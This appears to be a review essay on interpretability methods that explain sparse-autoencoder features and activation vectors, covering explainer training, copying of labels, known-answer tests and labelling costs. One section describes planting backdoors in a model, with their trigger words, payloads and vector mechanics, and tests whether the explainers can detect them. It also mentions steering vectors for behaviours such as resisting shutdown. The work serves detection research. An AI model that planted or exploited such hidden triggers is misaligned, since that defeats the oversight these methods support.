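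One explainer was a copy of the subject model, and two were closely related models, the earlier Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The other two, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, each needed a projection, a matrix that converts the subject model's vectors into ones the explainer can use. The projection started with random values and was trained along with the explainer. For the 70B model, the researchers also tried a projection first trained on ordinary text to match the two models' activity.

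The table gives scores out of 100. The judge column shows how well the explanation was graded as matching Neuronpedia's label. The other columns are simulation scores, based on how strongly the vector matches the subject model's activity at each token. Besides SAE features, the researchers tested whole activity vectors and differences in activity between two similar sentences, neither of which the explainers had trained on.

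| Source of the description | Features (judge) | Features (simulation) | Whole activity | Activity differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject model | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
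| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Lookup of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The lookup scored 58.5 just by copying the nearest label, because with so many labelled features, a new one often has a neighbour with a similar meaning. The subject model's own explainer scored almost 18 points higher, so copying the nearest label can't explain its whole score. But the lookup is a weak form of copying because it returns a single label, while a trained network could blend what it has learned from many neighbours.

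The results with less training data are harder to explain by copying. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, the Llama explainer's judge score was about 54, or 71% of its final score. This was close to the score of a lookup over the full set, while a lookup over the same number of labels as the explainer scored about 32. Qwen3-8B scored only about 25 with that many labels, probably because it was still learning to use another model's vectors.

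Pepper and colleagues provide stronger evidence against copying. Their simplest adapter multiplies every vector by the same number and adds the same vector to each, so it cannot store which label belongs to which feature. In one experiment, they trained it on vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics and then gave it SAE features from a Llama model. Text written from its descriptions made the feature fire 47.0% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the untrained method and 50.8% for the features' existing labels. The adapter was not trained on any features or feature labels, so the frozen model must have interpreted much of the direction itself.

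The untrained model's low judge score in the table also overstates how much it has to learn. Training added 36 points to the judge's score but fewer than 9 on simulation, where Neuronpedia's own labels scored only 43.3. The judge gives higher scores to descriptions that match Neuronpedia's wording and level of detail, and training teaches the model both. On whole activity, the untrained model beat the lookup, Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70B model, but its figures are an upper bound because the researchers kept the best of five descriptions for each vector.

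### Privileged access or a shared space

Belinda Li and colleagues think their results support the privileged access hypothesis. In their version, a model trained to explain its own internal computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, and on most measures better than a model almost nine times its size. When explaining whole activity, it scored more than twice as high as Qwen3-8B.

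A simpler explanation is that the advantage comes from sharing a representation space. If two models store "river" in roughly the same direction, either can use the other's vector. A model automatically shares a space with itself, so it would have this advantage even without self-knowledge.

Several of Belinda Li and colleagues' own results fit this reading:

- The two close relatives did as well as the subject model on the judge's score. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B's features, its chat version scored 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B itself only 43.5.
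- Pre-training the projection raised the 70B model's judge score from 63.9 to 74.1. On simulation for SAE features, it drew level with the subject model.
- Explainers whose activity was more like the subject model's generally gave better descriptions. By one measure, the similarity was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for the 70B model with the pre-trained projection and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B.

Belinda Li and colleagues themselves report the link with similarity, so the two readings differ partly in terminology. The evidence for SAE features suggests that "access" means little more than having a compatible representation space.

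A better translation did not remove the whole gap in their experiments. On whole activity, the 70B model still scored 33.8 with the pre-trained projection, compared with 49.7 for the subject model. The remaining gap could be a real advantage of self-explanation, or a single matrix may fail to carry some of the information across. Qwen3-8B had only a random projection to start from, so its scores don't show how well it could do with a good one.

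*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) used a more powerful translation method, a trained adapter with attention layers, to turn one model's activations into input for another, which then answered questions about the original text. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the answers' overlap with the reference wording was 0.286 when Llama explained them and 0.274 when the smaller Qwen3-4B did. Overall, results were largely comparable whether a model explained its own activations or another model's. However, the adapter was first trained to reconstruct the input text, so this shows that the text's content transfers between models, but not necessarily everything an SAE feature represents.

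Belinda Li and colleagues also found a self-advantage on two other tasks. In one, a model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the model would answer without the hint. Qwen3-8B's predictions exactly matched its own answers 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's matched Qwen's answers 58.1% of the time. This task involves no injected vectors, so a shared space for them can't explain the advantage. But a model's explainer of itself starts as a copy of that model, so it could work out how it would answer the question without the hint.

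The other task does involve a vector. The researchers replaced part of the model's activity with activity from another sentence, and the explainer had to predict how the output would change. Qwen3-8B predicted the effect on its own output exactly 64.0% of the time. A version that never received the vector scored 59.9%, more than the 54.1% that Llama-3.1-8B scored with it. Most of the self-advantage here therefore comes from something other than reading the vector.

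Research on models' explanations of their own behaviour is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations by a different model that gave the same answer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predict other models'. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even privileged access would not establish introspection, because a language model uses its internal activity for everything it does, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a review is positive.

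### Descriptions that only repeat the input

An explainer given a model's activations on real text can often answer correctly just by recovering the text. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked whether earlier tests had ruled this out in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They call information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model.

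The first test used factual questions on which other researchers had tested verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama-3.1-8B verbaliser trained on LatentQA, given only activity from the text, answered 64% correctly. Patchscopes, which needs no training, managed 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text also scored 64%. With Ministral-8B, the corresponding figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. Good scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a verbaliser learns anything from the activity beyond what the text says.

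The researchers then checked that the activity contains enough information to recover the text. They trained a model to reconstruct a passage from the layer 15 activity at every token, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Llama again answered about 64% of questions correctly, averaged over the six kinds. Reconstruction worked less well from the activity at a single token, and Llama answered about 30% correctly with the best version.

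To separate the verbaliser's knowledge from the subject model's, they fine-tuned the subject model on biographies of invented people. Each person had attributes such as a country and a favourite food. There were three versions of the data:

- When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. It had never seen the biographies, so the name alone may have been enough.
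- When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, this fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the subject model had learned.
- When the names and attributes were themselves made up, every method scored zero on all six attributes.

The researchers next trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts as well, using a larger set of people. The verbaliser then averaged 24% across the attributes when the subject model had been trained on the facts, and 27% when it had not. Training the subject model on the facts made no visible difference, which suggests that the verbaliser was relying on its own training.

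The experiment shows that these verbalisers fill gaps with their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that a better one would miss information that was clearly present. A simple classifier trained directly on the subject model's activity scored only about 25%, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method. Each attribute also had at most ten possible answers, so a verbaliser that knew the options could score around 10% or more by guessing.

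A verbaliser can supply an answer from its own knowledge even when the answer appears nowhere in the text. Pepper and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which it completed with "Athens". For 91.0% of 500 such sentences, at least one description of the model's activity mentioned the unstated link, here Plato, compared with 56.4% for the untrained method. However, the researchers had kept only sentences for which the model could name the link when asked. The same model acted as the verbaliser, so it could have supplied "Plato" from a vector that conveyed only "author of The Republic".

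### Training an oracle to look beyond the text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the recovery of nearby text explained many of the oracles' apparent successes, and that some others could come from the oracle's own knowledge. Bauer and colleagues, who call this recovery "text inversion", later tried to make it less useful in training.

To replace the LatentQA questions, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The answer was meant to be hard to work out from the text of the first part but plausibly present in the model's activity on that part. For example, the activity might already indicate which conclusion the model is likely to write later. The researchers also supplied activity from five neighbouring layers, took training text from the subject model's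 output, and doubled the injection strength.

One of their tests checks directly for text inversion. The oracle receives activity from the same tokens in two different contexts, and passes if its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would give the same answer both times. The improved oracle did considerably better on this test than the original.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given activity from only the last token. Given the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 and beat a model that read the full text. This is modest evidence that the oracle used information beyond the text. It could have recovered most of the text from 50 positions, but it still did better than a model that had all of it.

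Bauer and colleagues also trained a control model on the same objective but gave it the text so far instead of the activity. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't offer it as strong evidence. They say that if the result held up, oracles would be no better than text for monitoring a model. An oracle could still show whether a particular activity vector contains a piece of information.

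### When the only input is a direction

Text inversion is much less of a concern for a verbaliser that describes single features. A decoder direction does not come from a passage, so there is no hidden prompt to reconstruct, and SAEVerbalizer's written prompt is the same for every feature. Describing text is also useful here, because someone labelling a feature doesn't yet know which text makes it fire, whereas someone studying a model's activity on a passage already has the passage.

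World knowledge remains a problem in a different form, because a direction may convey a single word to which the verbaliser adds other words that often appear with it. This could explain why SAEVerbalizer produced "utmost importance" for a feature that fires on "utmost" before several different nouns. The results with invented people also suggest that when a large model explains a small model's features through an adapter, it may describe a distinction that the small model never learned.

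The concerns about copying and guessing apply fully to SAEVerbalizer. It was trained on up to 48,000 labels from the same dictionary as most of its test features, and its judge is lenient enough that the label of a similar feature would often pass. When Meng and colleagues injected two directions at once, it wrote phrases such as "love of coffee", which are not copies of one training label but could combine two.

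Meng and colleagues mainly compare the verbaliser with the untrained backbone, which had seen no feature labels and so could not copy them or produce the common ones more often. A verbaliser trained at one-twentieth of the normal injection strength still agreed with 44.5% of the low-index gold labels. A weak vector still carries some information about the feature, so this figure does not measure guessing alone. Training with no vector would measure that, and a lookup over the 48,000 training labels would show how much of the default verbaliser's agreement copying could explain.

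## Tests in which the right answer is known

Meng and colleagues built SAEVerbalizer to improve on labels inferred from activating examples, but they trained it on such labels and score it mainly by how often it agrees with them. This score can therefore penalise a description that is better than the label and reward a mistake copied from the labels.

Belinda Li and colleagues read the outputs that their judge had scored 0 and found a correct explanation among them. The feature, from Llama-3.1-8B, fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labels it as technical terms for computational processes, but the trained explainer described it as phrases that compare or contrast ideas.

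### How far agreement can be from accuracy

Reference agreement and true accuracy can differ only on features whose reference label is wrong, as long as the judge makes no mistakes of its own. If A is the agreement and w is the share of wrong labels, the true accuracy lies between

A − w and A + w

Suppose a verbaliser agrees with 56 of 100 labels, and ten of the labels are wrong. The number of correct descriptions could be as low as 46, if the verbaliser repeated all ten mistakes, or as high as 66, if it described those ten features correctly and was marked wrong each time.

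For unfiltered Neuronpedia labels, this range is too wide to be useful. Meng and colleagues checked 45 features with a coherent pattern by hand and found that 22 had wrong labels, so w is about 0.49. An agreement of 56% could then mean a true accuracy anywhere from 7% to 100%.

Meng and colleagues reply that their filter removes most bad labels, so agreement is a usable proxy for quality. This is reasonable, because a smaller w narrows the range. They also warn against treating the verbaliser's outputs as verified without independent checks.

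The filter still passes labels that fit only a feature's strongest examples, and it leaves features without a clear label untested. Meng and colleagues examined the verbaliser's output for a random sample of features from the whole dictionary, but published only selected cases and no score.

### Explainers that beat the "gold" labels

If the reference labels were completely accurate, no explainer could do better than them. On simulation, Belinda Li and colleagues' explainer scored 45.1, while the "gold" Neuronpedia labels it had learned from scored 43.3. The judge's score reverses that order, since the labels get 100 by definition and the explainer got 76.2. At least one of the two scores is therefore a poor measure of accuracy.

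Among the other explainers, too, agreeing more with the labels did not mean predicting activity better. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had the highest judge score of all, 77.1, but its simulation score of 42.7 was slightly below that of the labels.

The explainer's 1.8-point lead over the labels is still weak evidence that it is more accurate. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 points. The researchers also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may do best with descriptions typical of them. Finally, the simulation score measures how closely the model's activity matches the feature's vector, whereas the labels describe where the feature fires, which also depends on the encoder's bias and threshold.

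### Directions built from labelled text

A researcher who constructs a direction from text about a chosen concept knows what the direction ought to mean. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a concept when added to its activity. For each concept, they computed

v = average activity on 48 texts with the concept − average activity on 48 texts without it

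and scaled the result to length 1. If the two averages were (5, 2) and (2, 2), the difference would be (3, 0). The second number is the same in both sets of texts, so it cancels.

The test covered 334 text concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The MAEM, a model trained to write text that reproduces a given direction, received the vector for each concept and wrote eight texts. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the texts and picked the concept from ten descriptions. The nine wrong options came from the same genre as the right one, so recognising the genre was not enough. Vectors within a genre were also very similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.73.

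A second set of vectors represented 119 behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The researchers trained each vector on pairs of statements, one that someone with the behaviour would make and one that they wouldn't. The ten options were five behaviours and their opposites, so a method could identify the right subject but still fail by choosing the opposite behaviour.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 10%.

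| What the judge read | AxBench concepts | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM texts | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Natural language autoencoder descriptions | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Summary of the tokens linked to the vector (J-lens) | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Best matches in a 10-million-token corpus | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Texts from the untrained model | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Real texts with the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |

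The differences between the MAEM and the natural language autoencoder (NLA) are small enough to be due to chance. Neither had trained on steering vectors, so neither could have copied a label from a similar vector. The last control rules out the possibility that the texts would suit any vector. When the judge read AxBench texts written for a different vector, it chose that other vector's concept 97% of the time.

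Most behaviour-inferred labels start with a corpus search, which often pointed to the wrong concept here. For a vector built from texts about plant viruses, the judge chose the right answer only when given the MAEM's texts. With every other method, the judge chose scientific research and medical conditions.

However, picking from ten options is much easier than writing a label. In one MAEM text for the desire to remove safety precautions, Nikola Tesla regrets that the laws of nature restrict the efficiency of machines, because this limits the good they could do. The judge identified the behaviour from all eight sets of MAEM texts, but a reader without the options might never have thought of safety precautions.

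The judge can also miss a correct reading. For a vector that represents structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but the items were political and the judge relied on their content.

Results were worse for code and mathematics, which are not in the table. The MAEM scored 69.5% on 128 code concepts and 42.1% on 38 mathematical ones. The judge scored only 50.0% on mathematics even with real texts, which means the test itself accounts for much of the low score there.

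The "known" answer is slightly uncertain too, because texts with and without a concept may differ in other ways, and the vector picks up every consistent difference. The researchers checked the vectors by adding each one to the model's activity and showing the judge what the model wrote. The judge identified 85.6% of the AxBench concepts and 86.8% of the behaviours. Most of the vectors therefore carry the intended concept, but when a method fails on one of the others, the vector may be the cause.

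### Associations planted in a model

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained backdoors into Qwen3.6-27B. A backdoor makes a model produce a fixed response, the payload, after a particular trigger. One backdoor made the model respond to the word "Norway" with "rage, hate, destroy", and another made it respond to the code 864 with "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom".

Each backdoor was a very small addition to one layer. Leaving out a gating term, it changes the activity x to

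x + (a · x) w

The read vector a determines how strongly the backdoor responds, and the write vector w determines what it adds. If a is (1, 0), the backdoor adds 4w when the activity is (4, 1) and nothing when it is (0, 3). An SAE feature has the same two parts, an encoder direction and a decoder direction, so these backdoors closely imitate a feature whose trigger and effect somebody chose.

Thirty-two backdoors had a word as the trigger, and 16 had a three-digit code. Both kinds worked when tested on new prompts. The word backdoors responded to 97.7% of prompts containing their trigger and 2.0% of control sentences. The code backdoors responded to 95.3% of prompts with the right code and 0.1% of those with another backdoor's code.

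The MAEM then wrote 16 short texts for each vector. The table gives the percentage of these texts that contained the trigger or a payload word, and the same percentage for the 16 best matches from 10 million short corpus passages. The corpus figures for word backdoors cover only 16 of the 32.

| Vector and what it should reveal | MAEM | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector, payload of a word backdoor | 85 | 2 |
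| Read vector, trigger word | 69 | 49 |
| Write vector, payload of a code backdoor | 21 | 2 |
| Read vector, three-digit code | 0 | 5 |

These figures are upper bounds because the researchers tried each vector in both directions and kept the better result. They tried both because reversing both vectors leaves a backdoor unchanged. Counting both directions, the MAEM named the trigger word in only 35% of texts. SAE features would not need to be tried in both directions, because a feature fires only at positive values and its direction has a definite sign. At most 2% of the same texts matched a different backdoor's payload, so the successes were not luck.

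The MAEM produced no correct codes in 512 attempts. About a quarter of the texts contained a number, and they were about things such as equations and running totals. The texts apparently reflected that the vector concerned numbers, but not which number. Reference agreement would probably not detect this failure, because its judge accepts a broader category as a match, such as "numbers" for 864.

Planting an association does not fully determine what each vector means, because the researchers choose the trigger and the payload but training determines the vectors. In an earlier version, all the triggers appeared in the same sentence frame, and the read vectors came to encode the payload. Given the read vector for "lighthouse", the MAEM wrote about volcanoes, the payload. This counted as a failure to name the trigger, although it may have described the vector correctly. Putting each trigger in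 sentences about its own subject mostly fixed the problem, but the MAEM still wrote about the payload in 20% of texts for the read vectors of word backdoors.

These tests also reveal a weakness in the MAEM's built-in check, which measures how closely a text's activity matches the direction. For the write vectors of word backdoors, the best MAEM texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.066, about the same as the best corpus passages for random directions (0.065). The corpus passages for the write vectors scored higher, at 0.088, but named the payload about a fortieth as often as the MAEM texts, so the check alone would have favoured the wrong texts.

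Each of these backdoors was almost alone in its layer, whereas many SAE features share the same space. In an earlier experiment with a predecessor of the MAEM, the researchers trained 17 behaviours into one larger addition. The training succeeded for only seven, and the predecessor recovered the triggers of four and the payloads of two.

### Artificial units

Researchers can also build the thing to be explained from scratch. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) did this in *FIND*, a benchmark of functions designed to resemble parts of a neural network, each with a known description. An explainer tries inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function. Language models could sometimes work out a function's structure, but they tended to capture its overall behaviour and miss local details. Because the correct descriptions are known, these omissions can't be attributed to a bad reference.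 Labels for real features often have the same fault.

This test doesn't work for verbalisers, because the functions are not part of a language model's residual stream and so have no direction to inject. The artificial activations that Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption have known directions, but those directions have no meaning a person could name. Zhang and Wang's 80 synthetic features have correct explanations, but they test scoring methods, not explainers. To test a verbaliser, an artificial dictionary would need directions that a real language model uses and whose meanings the dictionary's designers had specified in words, and the planted backdoors come closest to meeting these requirements.

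Feldhus and Kopf call for a standard benchmark of model components with agreed "gold" descriptions. This would make methods easier to compare, but people can agree on a description that is wrong. If they based the descriptions on activating examples, the benchmark would be circular in the same way as Neuronpedia's labels.

### From constructed directions to discovered features

Success on constructed directions shows that a trained model can identify a concept from a vector alone, but it doesn't show how often this would work for the features in an SAE dictionary. A constructed direction starts from a concept that somebody could already name, whereas nobody chose the meaning of an SAE feature, and the feature may not have one that fits in a phrase.

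The MAEM results suggest that success on tests with known answers may not carry over to real SAE features. MAEM texts beat corpus search by 34 points on AxBench concepts, but on real SAE features, labels based on corpus passages had higher detection scores than those based on MAEM texts. The NLA's descriptions did about as well as MAEM texts on AxBench concepts, but were barely better than guessing when used directly as labels for SAE features.

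The reversal is partly due to the tests. Detection favoured the corpus labels, and the researchers did not run the opposite test, in which the passages to sort would be MAEM texts. Detection also requires a label of the right breadth, while one good example may be enough to pick a concept from ten. But a useful feature label has to meet these demands, so a high score on constructed directions is a poor substitute for testing on features.

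Failures on these tests seem to carry over to SAE features better than successes do. The MAEM could not name the three-digit codes, and it also has trouble with SAE features that respond to formatted digits. For 40.4% of those features, none of the eight texts activated the feature, compared with 11.6% of features overall.

### Testing by intervention

Researchers can control what they do to a feature even when nobody knows what it means. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) turns each explanation into two testable claims. The observational claim is that the neuron fires on all text about the concept the explanation names and on no other text. The causal claim is that the model uses the neuron to process that concept, so changing the neuron's activation should change the output as the explanation predicts.

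They applied both tests to the explanations of GPT-2 neurons that Bills and colleagues generated with GPT-4. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so explanations of SAE features might do better.

Feldhus and Kopf consider tests of a feature's effect on the output the most rigorous, and note that most automatic scores still measure only correlation. An intervention avoids the circularity because the subject model's response doesn't depend on any existing label. But it mainly tests a label's claim about the feature's effect, so a label can pass and still be wrong about what makes the feature fire.

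Meng and colleagues report no test of SAEVerbalizer's explanations against constructed directions, planted backdoors or the subject model's output. A test against constructed directions would be fairly easy to run, because the verbaliser accepts any vector from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could build steering vectors at that layer from labelled text and check whether the explanations match the labelled concepts.

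## What it costs to explain a whole dictionary

Meng and colleagues give cost as their second reason for explaining features from decoder directions. Summarising examples means running a corpus through the subject model and calling a describing model for every feature, then doing both again for each new dictionary. At current prices, though, describing 262,144 features this way costs roughly $15 to $600, depending on which model writes the labels. Training a verbaliser saves money only if it can learn from a small number of labels or from labels that already exist, or if people reuse it. Checking the explanations can cost much more than writing them.

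### What each route pays for

| | Once | For each dictionary | For each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising examples | Nothing | Running the corpus, storing activations | Retrieving examples, calling a describing model |
| Trained verbaliser | Labels, filtering, training | Nothing, at the same layer | Generating a few tokens |
| Checking either one | Nothing | Running the corpus, if nobody has yet | Calling a judge model |

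Running the corpus through the model is a small part of the total cost. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running 10 million tokens through a 27-billion-parameter model takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a third of that speed, the job takes about an hour and a half on one chip. One run can serve several dictionaries.

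Storage is also modest. If at most 60 features fire on each token, there are at most 600 million activations. Storing the feature's number, the position and the strength for each activation in 12 bytes takes about 7 gigabytes in total.

Larger dictionaries need more text because more of their features fire rarely. In the Gemma-2-9B dictionary of about 131,000 features that Paulo and colleagues studied, 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. A feature that fires once per million tokens would provide only ten examples from that sample, so collecting 40 would take four times as much text.

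### Prices in 2024 and now

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.57 cents per feature). Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 (13 cents per feature).

Most of the $200,000 was probably for scoring. Describing a feature took about 963 tokens of input and 30 of output, while simulating it on just five passages took about 24,000 tokens of input and 1,600 of output. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a million descriptions cost $3,400 and a million simulations cost $96,000. Detection or fuzzing on five passages cost $2,540. The $8,500 total probably includes a short detection or fuzzing test, since the descriptions alone would have cost about $5,100.

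Small models are now much cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists OpenAI's gpt-6-luna at the same rates as Haiku. At EleutherAI's token counts, describing and briefly scoring the 1.5 million features would now cost about $290 with Haiku or $5,900 with Sonnet. Both companies halve their prices for batch jobs, which return results later.

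A fuller check costs far more. Paulo and colleagues needed about 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens per feature to run detection on 100 passages. The table combines these counts with EleutherAI's counts for descriptions to give the batch price for a dictionary of 262,144 features.

| Model | Describing every feature | Scoring every description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $15 | $240 |
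| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $290 | $4,770 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $580 | $9,540 |

These are rough estimates. Newer models may divide text into tokens differently, and some write out their reasoning first, which adds to the output. But about 70% of the detection input is repeated text, for which providers can charge less.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200 per million features, which looks too low. The prompt for each description includes forty passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens per feature. Their scoring costs imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens, so the passages alone would cost about $435 per million features. Detection scoring would still cost over ten times as much, at $5,880 per million features.

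### How many features there are

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that producing its dictionaries involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. These storage and training requirements are the same however people explain the features.

The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) lists SAEs for every layer of the base and chat versions of five sizes of Gemma 3. Each layer has SAEs at three sites, in two widths and at two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have a total of 188 layers, so these SAEs hold about 630 million features, not counting the extra dictionaries at selected layers. Describing all these features with Haiku at batch prices would cost about $35,000, and scoring each description on 100 passages would cost about $570,000.

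Few people need all of them. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at four layers of each model for finding features connected to the model's behaviour, and suggests that the 262,000-feature version with medium sparsity will suit most users. Four such dictionaries hold about 1.05 million features, which Haiku could describe for about $58.

### What it takes to train a verbaliser

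The largest SAEVerbalizer runs took about two hours on four A100s, or about eight GPU-hours. The 1B and 4B versions took about an hour on one A100. These figures don't include the GPU time for the labels or the filtering.

For the default verbaliser, this omission may be large. At least 19% of the features in its dictionary met the training standard, so finding 48,000 usable labels could have required labelling as many as 250,000 features, almost the whole dictionary. Neuronpedia had already labelled these features from examples, so Meng and colleagues did not have to, but they acknowledge that producing such labels takes a lot of compute.

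Filtering adds a similar number of calls. In the first round, the judge reads long instructions and up to 12 passages of up to 37 tokens each, so a filtering call is about as large as a call that writes a description.

A smaller training set requires considerably less labelling. Even if only 19% of labels pass the filter, getting 1,500 usable ones means labelling about 7,800 features, or 3% of the dictionary, though the resulting verbaliser's explanations match fewer reference labels.

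Once trained, a verbaliser takes very little compute to run. The prompt is the same for every feature except at its last four tokens, where the direction is inserted, so the model can process the rest once and reuse the result. Each feature then needs only those four tokens and at most 15 new ones. That comes to about 5 million tokens for the whole dictionary, compared with about 260 million that a describing model would read and write.

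### The extra cost of SAEExplainer

He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer on a single A100. For the 8B and 9B models, learning from labels took about an hour, as did each of the two rounds of preference training. Building the preference data took another three to four hours per round, for a total of 9 to 11 GPU-hours. The 27B model took about twice as long.

The preference data takes so long because each feature has six candidate explanations and each candidate has four texts. With 10,000 features, one round requires 60,000 calls to the model that writes the texts, and the subject model then has to process 240,000 texts. The calls need not be expensive. At about 400 input and 150 output tokens per call, two rounds would cost about $14 with Haiku at the standard price.

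SAEExplainer learns from unfiltered labels, so it needs no filtering step. But its training used 15,000 of the 16,384 features in each Gemma-2-9B dictionary, 10,000 of them with labels, leaving fewer than 1,400 new ones to explain. At that scale, the reason to train it is to get better labels, not to save money. He et al. acknowledge that it needs more compute and time than methods that write each explanation in a single pass.

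### When a verbaliser becomes cheaper

Suppose someone wants to explain K dictionaries of N features each. The two routes cost

examples: K(a + Nc)

verbaliser: S + KNv

where a is the cost of running the corpus for one dictionary, c is the cost of describing one feature from examples, v is the cost of generating one explanation with the verbaliser, and S is the cost of preparing the verbaliser. The verbaliser is cheaper when

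K > S / (a + N(c − v))

If an A100 costs $2 an hour, training costs $16. If only 19% of labels pass the filter, 250,000 labels are needed to get 48,000 usable ones. The other assumed costs are $4 per dictionary for running the corpus, $2 per dictionary for the verbaliser's output, and $20 for filtering the 250,000 labels. If Sonnet writes those labels at the batch price, they cost $278, and running the corpus to get the examples costs another $4. S is therefore 16 + 20 + 278 + 4 = $318. Labelling each dictionary costs 4 + 292 = $296 from examples and $2 with the verbaliser, so the verbaliser saves $294 per dictionary. The break-even point is 318/294, or about 1.1 dictionaries. A higher pass rate would lower both S and the break-even point.

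The table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming that filtering and training costs are proportional to the number of labels.

| Training labels | S, Sonnet | Break-even dictionaries, Sonnet | S, Haiku | Break-even dictionaries, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 new | $318 | 1.1 | $54 | 3.2 |
| 48,000 existing | $36 | 0.12 | $36 | 2.2 |
| 1,500 new | $14 | 0.05 | $6 | 0.3 |

With 1,500 new labels from Sonnet, the verbaliser pays for itself after about 12,000 features. Haiku is cheaper, so the verbaliser saves less on each feature it explains, and with 48,000 new Haiku labels, breaking even could take more than three full dictionaries.

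Each SAEVerbalizer model works with directions from one layer, so whether there are enough dictionaries for it to pay off depends on the layer. Most layers in Gemma Scope 2 have four residual-stream dictionaries, which together hold as many features as about 2.1 dictionaries of 262,144 features each. At a 19% pass rate, that is too few for the verbaliser trained on 48,000 new Haiku labels to pay off. The four selected layers have up to 12 such dictionaries each, with as many features as about 16 of that size, which is more than enough. An adapter can extend a verbaliser to other models, but training one adds to S.

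The calculation does not adjust for differences in explanation quality, and it excludes failed runs and researchers' time. With Haiku, the verbaliser saves only about $17 per dictionary, so quality or convenience could easily matter more than price.

### If every explanation needs a check

Now suppose that a judge must test every explanation by detection, at a cost of q per feature. The verbaliser no longer avoids the corpus, because the judge needs passages on which each feature does and does not fire. The costs become

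examples: K(a + Nc + Nq)

verbaliser: S + K(a + Nv + Nq)

The checking cost is the same on both sides, as is the cost of running the corpus, so the condition is

K > S / (N(c − v))

For 48,000 new Haiku labels, the break-even point rises from 3.2 dictionaries to about 4. For Sonnet labels, it stays at about 1.1, because the corpus was a tiny part of the cost.

The saving varies much more as a percentage of the total cost. If Haiku writes descriptions from examples and also judges them, explaining a dictionary costs about $257. Using an already trained verbaliser to write the descriptions reduces this to about $245, a saving of 5%. If Sonnet does both jobs, the saving is about 6%. If Sonnet writes the descriptions and Haiku judges them, the saving is 54%, because the verbaliser replaces the more expensive model.

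Other checks move computation to the subject model. For generative accuracy, a language model writes ten sentences of 15 to 30 words for each feature, or about 300 tokens in total. Testing a whole dictionary this way means running nearly 80 million tokens through the subject model, about eight times as many as in the original corpus. Checking only whether the feature fires needs no corpus, but the usual success threshold is half the feature's highest activation recorded on a corpus.

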